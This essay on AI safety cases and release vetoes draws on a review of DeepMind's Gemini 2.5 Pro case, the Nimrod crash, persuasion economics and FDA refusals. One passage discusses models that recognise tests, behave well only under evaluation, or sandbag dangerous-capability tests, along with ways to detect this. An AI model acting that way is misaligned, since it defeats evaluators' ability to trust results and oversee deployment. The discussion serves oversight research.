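DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters that Barrett and colleagues list, including doubts about the tests and about oversight of AI agents. But DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. The defeaters it missed were mostly about the scope of the claim, the need for both abilities, and the difference between a bare model and a deployed system.

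The review has limits too. The team's only contact with DeepMind was a clarification of the top claim before the project began and comments on a draft near the end, which is less than METR had in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. DeepMind may have a system description and a hazard analysis that it did not publish. It is also unclear whether the safety case informed any decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card, a public summary of the model, cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is too strict if DeepMind meant the case as research. They also praised the case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and developers that publish less give outsiders fewer mistakes to find.

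### Tests that make a model look safer than it is

Some of these weaknesses also occur in documentation for bridges or aircraft. Others arise because testers have to draw out a model's abilities, developers keep changing models, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which matters most when the safety case argues that the model cannot do something. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to disclose the prompts, the tools, the criteria for success, the reasons for each threshold, and any measures to bring out hidden abilities. Without these details, a committee can't tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it.

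Developers often test an early checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from partway through its training, because the final model doesn't exist yet. Engineers usually handle later changes through change control, which means recording what changed and repeating the tests that the change could affect. Heron's team might repeat a tenth of the filter test on the current model on Monday night. If the results match, the committee has some reason to rely on the older, larger test; otherwise, the team has to repeat all of it.

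A model that recognises tests is harder to assess, because it might behave well only while being tested or deliberately score badly on tests of dangerous abilities (known as sandbagging). DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but, according to Barrett and colleagues, did nothing to reduce it. They describe DeepMind's argument as circular. DeepMind inferred from poor scores that the model lacked strategic awareness, but a model with that awareness would have a reason to score poorly. The tests recorded the model's behaviour, so they could not distinguish a model that lacked awareness from one that had it but did not act on it.

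Barrett and colleagues count the lack of proof that a model is not sandbagging as a gap. A committee could instead ask for specific checks, such as whether further attempts to bring out hidden abilities raise the model's score, or whether examining its internal workings shows that it has recognised the test.

Developers can also report results without a measure of uncertainty. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Comparisons with people are also uncertain when few people took part. DeepMind said that readers should take its human baselines with "a pinch of salt" and called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". These admissions help a reviewer, but they don't show whether a better baseline would change the conclusion.

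Tests alone cannot show that a catastrophe is unlikely enough, so Barrett and colleagues also want evidence about how the developer works, including who can escalate a concern and who can veto a release. They argue that without such arrangements, nothing prevents commercial pressure from overriding a safety judgement.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the later inquiry, explained in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes, and that the fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

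The Nimrod had a safety case, but the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

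According to the report's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot duct that later ignited the fuel on XV230, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The project team did not read the reports carefully and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

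On paper, the Nimrod had the protections that reformers usually ask for: a written safety case, a customer who had to accept it, and an independent adviser. A stronger veto would have made no difference, because nobody who could have objected had read the safety case. A careful reader could have found many of the gaps by counting the open hazards. Hazard H73 became harder to catch once the project team had rated it, because its entry was no longer blank. To catch it then, a reviewer would have had to ask what evidence supported the "Tolerable" rating.

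Few people expected to find anything. The Review describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, much as NASA's managers had relied on 24 successful shuttle flights. In *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech on the website of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Haddon-Cave said that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no alarm, using Vaughan's phrase "the normalization of deviance". In November 2004 a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, which the Review described as an obvious warning.

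The Review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. But the Review was written after the fire's origin was known, which makes the hazard look easier to find than it was. A single disaster also can't show how often safety cases miss hazards like this one, because there are no inquiries into flights that land safely.

### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks carelessness is only part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Someone asked to write one starts from that conclusion, and is likely to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence that doesn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among her main objections,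 along with engineers' use of safety cases to provide assurance after the fact. Readers may become biased too. In a 2014 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae reported her view that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries.

Buhl and colleagues place the burden of proof on the developer. A committee can use that standard to judge the document, but it doesn't change how the document is written, so Heron's product team can accept the burden and still spend all week collecting favorable evidence.

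Specialists disagree about how serious confirmation bias is in safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk credible but reject the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Peter Ladkin, replying to Rae, asked why people who check civil aviation designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. Good checking in civil aviation would suggest that people can control the bias, but not that the safety case format is free of it.

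Leveson also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputes this. Even if the rates are higher, the comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any regulation and governments may require safety cases in the industries that worry them most. Supporters don't have much better data. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

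Assurance 2.0 addresses the charge of bias by assigning some people to attack the safety case. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not safe to deploy, an approach they credit to Leveson. They found serious problems that DeepMind had missed. But many of these were apparent on the team's first reading, before the structured analysis began, and the members with the most relevant experience found more of them. Part of the benefit may therefore come from knowledgeable, sceptical outsiders rather than from Assurance 2.0 itself. Nobody has tested this by giving the same safety case to one team that uses the method and one that does not. Adversarial reviewers are also biased towards finding fault, so someone still has to decide which doubts are serious.

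Feakins and colleagues respond to a related worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms an earlier decision, though they don't mention Leveson by name. They recommend starting early, with risk management. Engineers log the hazards they identify, remove those they can, reduce the others, and record the remaining risk. A named risk owner then either accepts that risk or pays for more work. In their view, the final document records choices that engineers have already made, so its author has less need to invent a justification at the end.

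This is a good answer to the complaint about after-the-fact assurance, but it is less convincing as a cure for confirmation bias. The Nimrod team listed and rated hazard H73, but the rating was wrong because they already believed the aircraft was safe. A hazard log helps only if someone who does not share the team's assumptions challenges its entries.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to rename safety cases "risk cases", which would at least have directed writers' attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on air safety cases, instead has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

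### Grounds for refusal

Every safety case has defects, and a committee that refused a release over any defect would never approve one. A reasonable rule is to refuse when correcting a defect could reverse the safety case's conclusion and nothing else in the file rules that out. The committee can record other defects, set a date for fixing them, and let the release go ahead. The same defect can justify refusal in one case but not in another, depending on what the developer is trying to prove.

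| Defect | Refuse if | Note it if |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not define the harm or the acceptable risk | No result could count as refuting the top claim | The safety framework gives a definition and the case plainly relies on it |
| The case does not describe the system or its setting | Users will get tools, memory or access that the tests left out | The tests used a more powerful and less protected version than the one for release |
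| The tests used an earlier checkpoint | Later training could have changed the behaviour in question | The team repeated a sample on the final version and the results matched |
| A premise has no evidence | The top claim fails without it | A separate, well-supported argument leads to the same conclusion |
| Testers made little effort at elicitation | The case relies on the model being unable to do something | The case already assumes that the model can do it |
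| The model may have recognised the tests | The conclusion depends on its good behaviour or poor scores | The safeguards would hold even if the model were capable and uncooperative |
| Results have no margin of error | A plausible margin would cross the limit | The result would stay well within the limit under any plausible margin |
| A hazard or defeater remains open | It could lead to severe harm and nobody has assessed the risk | A named person has accepted the risk and recorded a sound reason |
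| The case has no expiry conditions | The developer plans updates that could invalidate it | The committee can attach an end date to its approval |

Under this rule, DeepMind's safety case would not have justified deployment. It did not define severe harm, describe the system or give evidence for the premise about oversight, so a committee could not have known what it was approving. The committee could have noted the departures from CAE notation. Whether the noise in the human baselines mattered would depend on how far the model's scores fell below them. Gemini 2.5 Pro may still have been safe, and DeepMind may have been able to supply what was missing.

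A committee may find grounds for refusal in less than four person-months. Barrett and colleagues say that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case quickly over problems they found early, and asked for the missing material before studying the rest. An early refusal saves the reviewers' time and gives the product team longer to respond. But it leaves most of the file unexamined, so fixing the stated defects is not enough for approval.

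Minor defects can also add up. One overlapping test or small sample may not matter, but ten defects that all make the model look safer should worry a committee more than ten that bias the results in different directions. Reviewers cannot use the list to decide how many defects are too many. The list also doesn't cover hazards that nobody has thought of, so Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to work out for themselves how a system could cause harm before they read the developer's account.

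## Why the threat of refusal should change the evidence, and how it can fail to

If Heron's committee refuses the release because the filter test is six weeks old, the company gets one new test. It gains more if other teams hear about the refusal and start testing their final versions without being asked. The argument that they will do so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers want to release their models.
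2. Good evidence costs time and money, so developers produce less of it than they could.
3. The review body refuses weak submissions.
4. Developers expect these refusals.
5. Developers therefore produce stronger evidence, and produce it earlier.

### What the argument needs

The threat of refusal can change the evidence only if the desire to release the model influences the people who control the testing. If a separate evaluation team writes Heron's file and gains nothing from a launch, the threat affects the team's work only if the product head responds by giving it more staff and computing time. The threat is also weak if the company can earn nearly as much from using the model internally as from releasing it.

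The threat of refusal can lead a team to produce new evidence only if someone knows how to produce it and doing so costs less than the launch is worth. Otherwise, refusals stop releases without improving the evidence submitted for review. If the team already has the evidence, the threat can change only what the team reports.

The committee has to treat strong and weak files differently. If it refuses everything, teams have as little reason to test as if it approved everything. Telling the files apart takes time and expertise.

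Developers must also expect a refusal to be likely and expensive enough to be worth avoiding. Suppose a new filter test costs Heron's team $400,000, mostly in sales lost during the two-week wait. The team can run the new test first or submit the old one. If the committee refuses, the team has to run the new test anyway and wait for a second review, which costs another $200,000. If the chance of refusal is r, submitting the old test costs r × $600,000 on average, so it is cheaper than running the new one first when r is below two thirds. If the second review cost nothing, submitting the old test would be cheaper whenever the committee might miss the problem.

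Overrides weaken the incentive further. If the committee refuses 80% of such files but the chief executive overrides half of the refusals, the effective chance of refusal is 40%, and the team submits the old test. The company could restore the incentive by overriding less often or by sending refused files to the back of the queue.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. A team that fears refusal will look for the least demanding way to avoid it, which may be a test that is easy to pass.

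### A test designed to persuade

Economists study this problem with a model of a sender, who chooses what to investigate, and a receiver, who decides. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) opens with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation and must by law report its full result. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

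The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all of the guilty defendants and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows only 30% are guilty. She understands exactly what the prosecutor is doing, but each conviction is reasonable on the evidence before her.

The same reasoning applies to a developer and a review committee. Suppose both believe that 70% of submitted models are safe, and the developer designs a test that safe models always pass. Let f be the chance that an unsafe model passes. Out of all submissions, a share of 0.7 are safe and pass, and a share of 0.3f are unsafe and pass. After a pass, the committee's confidence that the model is safe is therefore

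0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3f)

If the committee requires confidence S, the developer sets this expression equal to S and solves for f:

f = (0.7 / 0.3) × (1 − S) / S

For a standard of 0.95, f is 2.33 × 0.0526, or about 12%. The table gives the results for several standards.

| Confidence the committee requires | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Share of submissions released | Unsafe releases as a share of submissions |
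|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or less | No test | 100% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 58% | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.95 | 12% | 73.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.99 | 2.4% | 70.7% | 0.7% |

If the committee requires no more confidence than it already has, the developer can release every model without a test, so it runs none. Any higher standard makes the developer produce evidence, and the quality of that evidence rises with the standard. This simplest form of the incentive argument holds even though the developer cares only about launching.

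The developer has no reason to exceed the standard. Suppose the committee requires 95% confidence that a model is safe, and the developer chooses a test that only 5% of unsafe models pass. A pass would then justify almost 98% confidence, but the developer would release 71.5% of its models, compared with 73.7% under a test that just meets the standard. The developer also has no reason to let safe models fail, since that would reduce its launches and make a pass less convincing.

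The committee can gain little from such evidence. If an unsafe release does 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the break-even formula from the discussion of burdens of proof gives a standard of 0.95. At that standard, the gain from the safe releases is 0.7B, where B is the value of one safe release, and the loss from the unsafe ones is 0.0368 × 19B, which is also 0.7B. The average result is zero, the same as refusing every model, so the whole benefit of the test goes to the developer. The veto is still valuable, because releasing every model untested would lose 5B on average.

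A stricter standard of 0.99 changes this, raising the average gain to about 0.57B per submission. Suppose, though, that the developer submits a file that supports only 96% confidence. Approving it would yield 0.2B on average, so a committee that can only accept or refuse, and judges each file by itself, will approve it. A developer who foresees this will never aim for 99%. The committee therefore has to announce the stricter standard in advance and keep to it, even when a file that falls short would be worth approving on its own.

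The figures assume that the developer can design any test it likes at no cost and that every model that fails is certainly unsafe, whereas real tests cost money and fail some safe models. The 70% is also invented for illustration. The table therefore can't predict how many unsafe models a real committee would let through.

### Tests the committee never sees

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot hide or distort a result. They consider this realistic where the receiver can see that a study is under way and check its results later. Their example is medical research, where major journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. They also show that the sender can withhold a result without changing the outcome, provided the receiver knows which test the sender chose and can verify what the sender reports. A committee that knows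 about the test can draw its own conclusion from a missing result.

The numbers change if the committee doesn't know how often the developer tried. Suppose the developer runs the 12% test five times, each with a fresh random set of prompts, and reports only the best result. A safe model still passes every time. An unsafe model fails all five attempts with probability 0.877^5, or about 52%, so it passes at least once about 48% of the time. The committee believes that it has 95% confidence in the model it approves, but the true figure is

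0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.48) ≈ 0.83

Unsafe releases rise from 3.7% of submissions to about 14%, even though the report truthfully describes a test the model passed. The increase would be smaller if the five attempts used nearly the same prompts.

A committee that knows about the five attempts can compensate by requiring a test that an unsafe model passes only 2.6% of the time in a single attempt. A pass on the only attempt would justify about 99% confidence, and a pass on the best of five attempts would still justify 95%.

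*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a receiver who knows only how many tests the sender is likely to have run. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer wants to be 75% sure that it is good. If the seller can run two tests on average and shows only the best result, a pass on any one test has to justify 83% confidence at face value, because the buyer will discount it to 75%. The hidden tests don't mislead this buyer, but only because she knows roughly how many to expect.

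Conditional approval also tempts a team to test in secret and report only good results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who commits to one public test and can then run more in private. If the receiver can only say yes or no, a sender whose first test earns a yes has nothing to gain from another. A middle option can give the sender a reason to keep testing. Suppose the evidence on Heron earns it access for 200 customers. The team can secretly run a decisive test, report it if Heron passes and say nothing if Heron fails. It may gain a full launch, and as long as the committee suspects nothing, it keeps at least the 200 customers.

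A committee that does suspect this will trust the team less, which can hurt a team that has hidden nothing. Dai and colleagues find that this happens when the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender could have run. If the receiver knows the maximum, the sender can account for every test it could have run and so show that it has concealed nothing. An honest developer therefore has its own reason to want a complete record of its tests.

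These results assume that receivers reason perfectly. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment in which people played researchers and evaluators, gives some reason to doubt that real receivers do. The participants playing researchers selected samples to win approval much as theory predicts, but those playing evaluators departed significantly from the predicted behaviour. The option to manipulate the sample always benefited the researchers. A laboratory game differs greatly from a release decision, but a busy committee may well find it harder to discount evidence correctly than to follow a fixed rule.

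### Why silence can force disclosure

In the persuasion model, neither side knows at the start whether the AI model is safe. But a product team may already have a result and be deciding whether to show it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this situation in 1981, assuming that a seller must tell the truth but may leave things out.

In Georgiadis's version, from the lecture notes *Module 13*, the seller may report that quality is at least some level, or report nothing. Suppose a filter blocks 60%, 80%, 90% or 99% of attacks, with equal probability, and every team knows its own filter's figure. If no team reported anything, the committee would assume the average, about 82%. Teams with 90% or 99% would then do better by reporting. Once they do, the committee would assume that a silent team has 60% or 80%, an average of 70%, so the team with 80% reports too. Only the 60%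 team stays silent, and the committee can infer its figure. Economists call this unravelling.

Unravelling stops if the committee can't tell whether a team has a result. Suppose half the teams have never tested their filters, and those filters are as good on average as the others. The committee will then estimate a silent team's filter at about 78%, so the 80% team does better by reporting its result, but the 60% team does much better by staying silent. A committee can prevent this by making the test compulsory and treating a missing result as a failure.

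Compulsory tests don't help with a result the committee has never thought to ask for. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less than others over its lifetime. A sensible buyer would wonder which comparisons he left out, but she has to know something about furnaces to ask for the right ones.

### When the developer pays for the evidence

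Assuming that tests are free overstates the benefits of strict standards. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) includes the cost of research. An informer, such as a drug company, pays to keep studying a product while an evaluator watches the results. Good results raise both sides' confidence in the product, and bad results lower it. The informer stops when confidence is high enough for approval or too low to justify paying for more research.

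In this model, raising the approval standard also raises the level of confidence at which the informer gives up. Suppose Heron's team would keep testing until confidence fell to 40% if the standard were 80%. If the standard were 95%, the team might give up at 55% because it would have further to go. (These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect is Henry and Ottaviani's.) The committee then gets more evidence about models that look good and less about those that start badly. Some of the abandoned models are safe but did badly in their first tests by chance.

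Henry and Ottaviani compare evaluators with different powers. An evaluator who can only accept or reject a single request approves at the break-even point, because the informer needs to offer no more evidence than that. An evaluator who can keep asking for evidence demands more, since the informer pays for it, but the informer foresees this and gives up sooner. Both sides do better than this if the evaluator commits to a standard before research begins. She chooses a standard above break-even but below what she would demand case by case, and both gain because the informer continues for longer.

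This is a strong argument for telling Heron's team in January what its file must contain in June. It is also an argument against repeatedly asking for one more test. A committee that does this may get a better file from this team, but the next team may conclude that no file will ever be enough.

Their most uncomfortable result for supporters of a veto is that, once research is expensive enough, society does best with an evaluator who can give only a single yes or no. Society already loses too many good products when informers give up early, and a more powerful evaluator makes this worse. The evaluator also ignores the informer's benefit from approval, so she is stricter than society would want. But even the weakest evaluator in the comparison can refuse, so the result supports limiting repeated demands, not taking away the veto. How expensive research has to be for this to hold depends on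 the gains and losses at stake, which are much harder to estimate for frontier AI than for most drugs.

Henry and Ottaviani also report McClellan's finding that an evaluator may do best to lower the standard when results are poor, so that the informer does not give up. This is safe in theory because the standard never falls below break-even. In practice, lowering it after bad news could turn into the normalization of deviance seen at NASA, so a review body that is unsure of its break-even point has good reason to keep the standard fixed.

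### Who knows more, and who disagrees

The argument so far assumes that the committee understands everything it receives. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, consider a superior who knows much less than her subordinate. She tends to approve whatever he proposes, so he has what they call real authority, even though she has formal authority. His control increases when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent. They observe that directors who wait for a company's annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it because they have run out of time.

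In their model, an uninformed superior approves the subordinate's proposal because it is, on average, better for her than doing nothing. A safety committee could be in the opposite position. If it starts out 70% confident that a model is safe and requires 95%, it should refuse any file it can't assess. But after a long run of launches without a disaster, its members may start out 97% confident. They then have no reason to read the file, and the developer has no reason to improve it. The evidence a committee can get by threatening a veto therefore depends on its doubts as well as its powers.

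Aghion and Tirole also find that a superior's authority can discourage her subordinate from investigating. If she has a 50% chance of learning enough to choose the project herself, his expected reward for finding the project he prefers is halved. Giving him the decision restores his incentive to investigate. This argument applies better to a manager choosing among projects than to Heron's product head, who has already chosen her project and could launch it without investigating further if the decision were hers.

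Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study a case closer to her situation, in which an adviser wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion. He investigates harder than an adviser who agrees with her, because he expects the evidence to bring her round to his view and knows that if he brings none, she will suspect him of hiding something unfavourable. But he also withholds more of what he finds. If she hands him the decision, both reasons for investigating harder disappear and he may do less work.

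On this account, the veto helps because it leaves the decision with people whom the product team has to convince. It works best on a team that believes its model is safe and expects a test to confirm this. Che and Kartik find that an adviser who wants a particular decision has less incentive to investigate if he doubts that the evidence will support it. Heron's team may therefore test least when it has private doubts about the filter. The committee has to choose some of the tests itself so that those doubts are investigated.

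### How developers can avoid the pressure

The theory suggests several ways a veto could make the documents look better without strengthening the evidence, or could keep evidence from reaching the committee, even if nobody lies.

#### Selective reporting

The best-of-five calculation shows how much a team can gain by choosing which results to report. To prevent this, the team should register each test and its pass mark before running it, and the review body should not count any unregistered test in the model's favour. The testing software should record every run automatically, since a team that reports results selectively may also be selective about what it registers. Similarly, Henry and Ottaviani's conclusions about private research hold if the informer sees the results first, but only if the evaluator can see how long the research lasted.

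Registration also needs enforcement. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials due to report results in the United States in 2018 and 2019, of which only 40.9% met the one-year deadline. They also note that Merck delayed data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and that GSK concealed evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers. A review committee can enforce its own register more easily than most regulators can, by refusing to start a review until it receives the missing results.

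#### Tests built to be passed

A developer in the persuasion model openly designs the easiest test that will satisfy the committee. Registration doesn't prevent this, because the easy test can be registered and reported in full. The committee has to find out how often an unsafe model would pass. It could ask engineers to weaken Heron's filter in 20 different ways and run the test on each version. If 12 of the weakened versions pass, f is about 60%, and a pass by the real Heron should raise the committee's confidence only from 70% to about 80%.

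This check covers only the kinds of weakness that the engineers thought of. Outside testers can check for others, particularly if the product team doesn't see their questions in advance. A team that knows the questions can adjust the filter until it handles them correctly, and the result is then little evidence of how it would handle other attacks.

#### Fewer written doubts

A written doubt can delay a launch, and a lawyer suing the company could later quote it in court. If staff fear either outcome, they may raise doubts only in conversation, and the file will record fewer doubts than it did before the committee had a veto. Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts a similar effect even without lawsuits, since subordinates may communicate less when a superior can overrule them and has different enough interests.

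The committee can require every file to list its open doubts, and treat an empty list as a defect. It also has to make hiding a doubt worse for the team than admitting it. If admitting a doubt costs the team $400,000 in delay, and the committee has a 10% chance of discovering an omitted doubt, the penalty for omission would have to exceed $4 million, which few companies would impose. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% lowers that figure to $800,000, so a confidential channel from engineers to the committee may achieve more than harsher penalties. The fear of lawsuits is harder to remove. A record showing that the company found a doubt and dealt with it may help its defence, but a record showing that the chief executive overrode a doubt will not.

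#### Calling a release minor

Companies can't send every small change to a committee, so they exempt minor updates. A team that expects the committee to object may then split one large release into many small ones. Suppose a new version needs review only if it scores at least five points higher than the previous version on a test of dangerous abilities. Ten updates that each add two points would raise the score by 20 points without any review.

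The company can close this gap by comparing each update with the last version the committee reviewed. The third update would then be six points above that version and would need review. The committee, or someone else outside the product team, should also decide which changes count as minor and check a random sample of the exempted ones. Scores can fail to reflect important changes, such as giving the same model access to the web, so adding new tools or groups of users should trigger a review regardless of the score.

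#### Keeping the model inside the company

A veto on public release, however strict, has no effect if the developer stops applying for release. If Heron's committee demands evidence that would take six months to produce, the company may use the model for its own coding and research in the meantime. It would gain much of the benefit without the committee reviewing anything.

The charter could remedy this by extending the veto to internal deployment, with a looser standard at first. Developers learn about a model partly by using it, so a committee that forbade all internal use would lose some of the evidence it wants. The charter could allow a small group of staff to use Heron in a restricted setting, and require a full file before the model gets access to live systems or spreads across the company. The team would then need the committee's approval for the uses that make an unreleased model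 valuable, so it would again have a reason to produce the evidence.

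## What happened to evidence where weak submissions can be refused

An ideal test of the incentive argument would give a veto to randomly chosen review bodies and compare the submissions they receive with those sent to bodies without one. The nearest evidence comes from drug regulators, scientific journals and research ethics committees, which can all refuse weak work, but none of them has run that experiment. Governments that gave regulators more power often changed other rules at the same time, and many of the researchers under stricter review had volunteered for it.

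### The American drug law of 1962

Before 1962 a company could sell a medicine in the United States without showing that it worked. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the history. The law required accurate labels from 1906 and evidence of safety from 1938. In 1962 the Kefauver-Harris Amendments also required companies to show a drug's benefit in "adequate and well-controlled" trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, generally took this to mean at least two randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. Requiring a second trial makes it less likely that a drug is approved because of a single chance result.

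In the mid-1990s, about 81% of FDA drug approvals rested on two pivotal trials, the main trials meant to settle whether a drug works. The FDA's demand probably explains many of the second trials, because a company that already believes in its drug has little commercial reason to pay for one. But Narayan and colleagues give no figures for trials before 1962, and doctors were coming to expect randomised trials in the same decades anyway.

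The extra evidence took time and money to produce. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the amendments had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, and that consumers had lost on balance. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an opinion piece against slow ethics reviews, relies on his analysis. But even before 1962, companies had to show that their drugs were safe. The new law was aimed at drugs that did not work, so a measure of safety would miss much of its benefit. Peltzman's criticism is also compatible with companies having produced better evidence, because he was asking whether that evidence was worth the delay.

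An AI developer's leaders can usually override an internal committee and replace its members, powers that a drug company's chief executive doesn't have over the FDA. An internal veto will therefore probably have a weaker effect than the FDA's. One advantage of an internal committee is that it can ask for a test in the middle of development and may get the result within days.

### How the FDA turns down an application

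The FDA can refuse an application at two points. Within 60 days of receiving it, staff check whether it is complete enough to review. If it isn't, they send a refuse-to-file letter that lists what is missing. Otherwise they review it in full, then either approve it or refuse it with a complete response letter. This letter describes the specific deficiencies and may recommend ways to correct them, according to the FDA's public database *Complete Response Letters*.

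Refuse-to-file letters are rare. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* that the FDA sent them for 98 (4%) of 2,475 applications from 2008 to 2017 for new drugs or new uses of existing ones. The FDA gave 644 reasons for refusal in these letters, and 84.5% were scientific, such as missing data on safety or benefit. In about a quarter of the letters, the FDA noted that the company had ignored advice it received before submission, most often about trial design. A company can insist on a full review despite the letter, but the four that did so failed to win approval.

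As with any rarely used veto, the low rate could mean either that the threat of refusal works or that FDA staff are reluctant to carry it out. Even a complete file can be weak. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA turned down 151 of them at the first attempt.

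Many of these were refusals for lack of evidence. For 24 drugs, the company had not established the right dose. For 20, it had chosen a measure of success that did not capture a meaningful benefit to patients, such as a change in a laboratory value that nobody had linked to better health. For 11, it had tested the drug on people unlike those who would take it. Other refusals followed bad results. In trials of 11 drugs, patients on the new drug died at a higher rate than those on the comparison drug, and the FDA approved none of these drugs during the study period. Sacks and colleagues don't divide the 151 refusals neatly between the two kinds, partly because one application could have several faults.

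A failure rate of one half raises doubts about the incentive argument. These companies knew that the FDA could refuse, and had typically spent years on each drug, yet half of their files were not good enough. Some may have misjudged what the FDA wanted. Others may have weighed the extra work against the chance of refusal, as Heron's team did with a new filter test, and chosen to submit and be corrected. Sacks and colleagues recommend that companies and the FDA talk earlier and more often about doses, patients and measures of success. This would help companies that misjudge what the FDA wants, but would not deter those that choose to submit and be corrected.

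Nobody has a comparison group of drug applications written for a regulator that could not refuse them, and the files might have been far worse without the threat of refusal. The failure rate shows only that the threat does not bring every file up to the standard.

### What companies did after a refusal

Companies resubmitted 87 of the 151 drugs, and the FDA eventually approved 71, most of them at the second attempt. The median delay after the first refusal was 435 days.

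These drugs were more likely to win approval later if the only concern had been safety (24 of 39) than if it had been whether the drug worked well enough (15 of 48). Sacks and colleagues suggest that companies can sometimes address a safety concern by changing the label or managing the risk in use, but that these steps don't help if the drug does not work.

An approval after a refusal therefore doesn't always mean that the company produced new evidence. One drug won approval 47 days after its refusal, which is hardly enough time for a new clinical trial. An AI developer's equivalent of a label change would be to restrict Heron to 200 vetted customers. The restriction may well make the release acceptable, but the committee would know no more about the filter than before.

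Chahal and colleagues found a similar pattern after refuse-to-file letters. Companies resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications, typically about six months later, and the FDA had approved 38 of those by July 2019. Another 37 applications were still unresolved a median of six years after the first letter. The resubmitted applications did much better than those of the four companies that insisted on a review of their original files. This difference may reflect which companies chose to resubmit, since those that could fix their applications had good reason to do so, and the four that protested may have had nothing better to send.

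Reviewers also had to refuse some submissions more than once. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* covers 260 applications for HIV drugs intended for poorer countries. The FDA issued at least one deficiency letter for 95 of them, at least two for 42, and six for one application. The most common reason was problems with manufacturing and chemistry. Even when given a list of specific faults, companies did not always correct them on the next attempt.

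In Europe, companies often withdraw drug applications before receiving a formal refusal. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, studied 47 unsuccessful applications from 2021 to 2025. The European Medicines Agency's committee issued negative opinions on 16, and companies withdrew the other 31. Clinical study design was a major objection in 23 of the withdrawals. Nineteen companies withdrew without answering the list of questions they had received. Henry and Ottaviani's model of costly research predicts such withdrawals, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the abandoned drugs would have helped patients.

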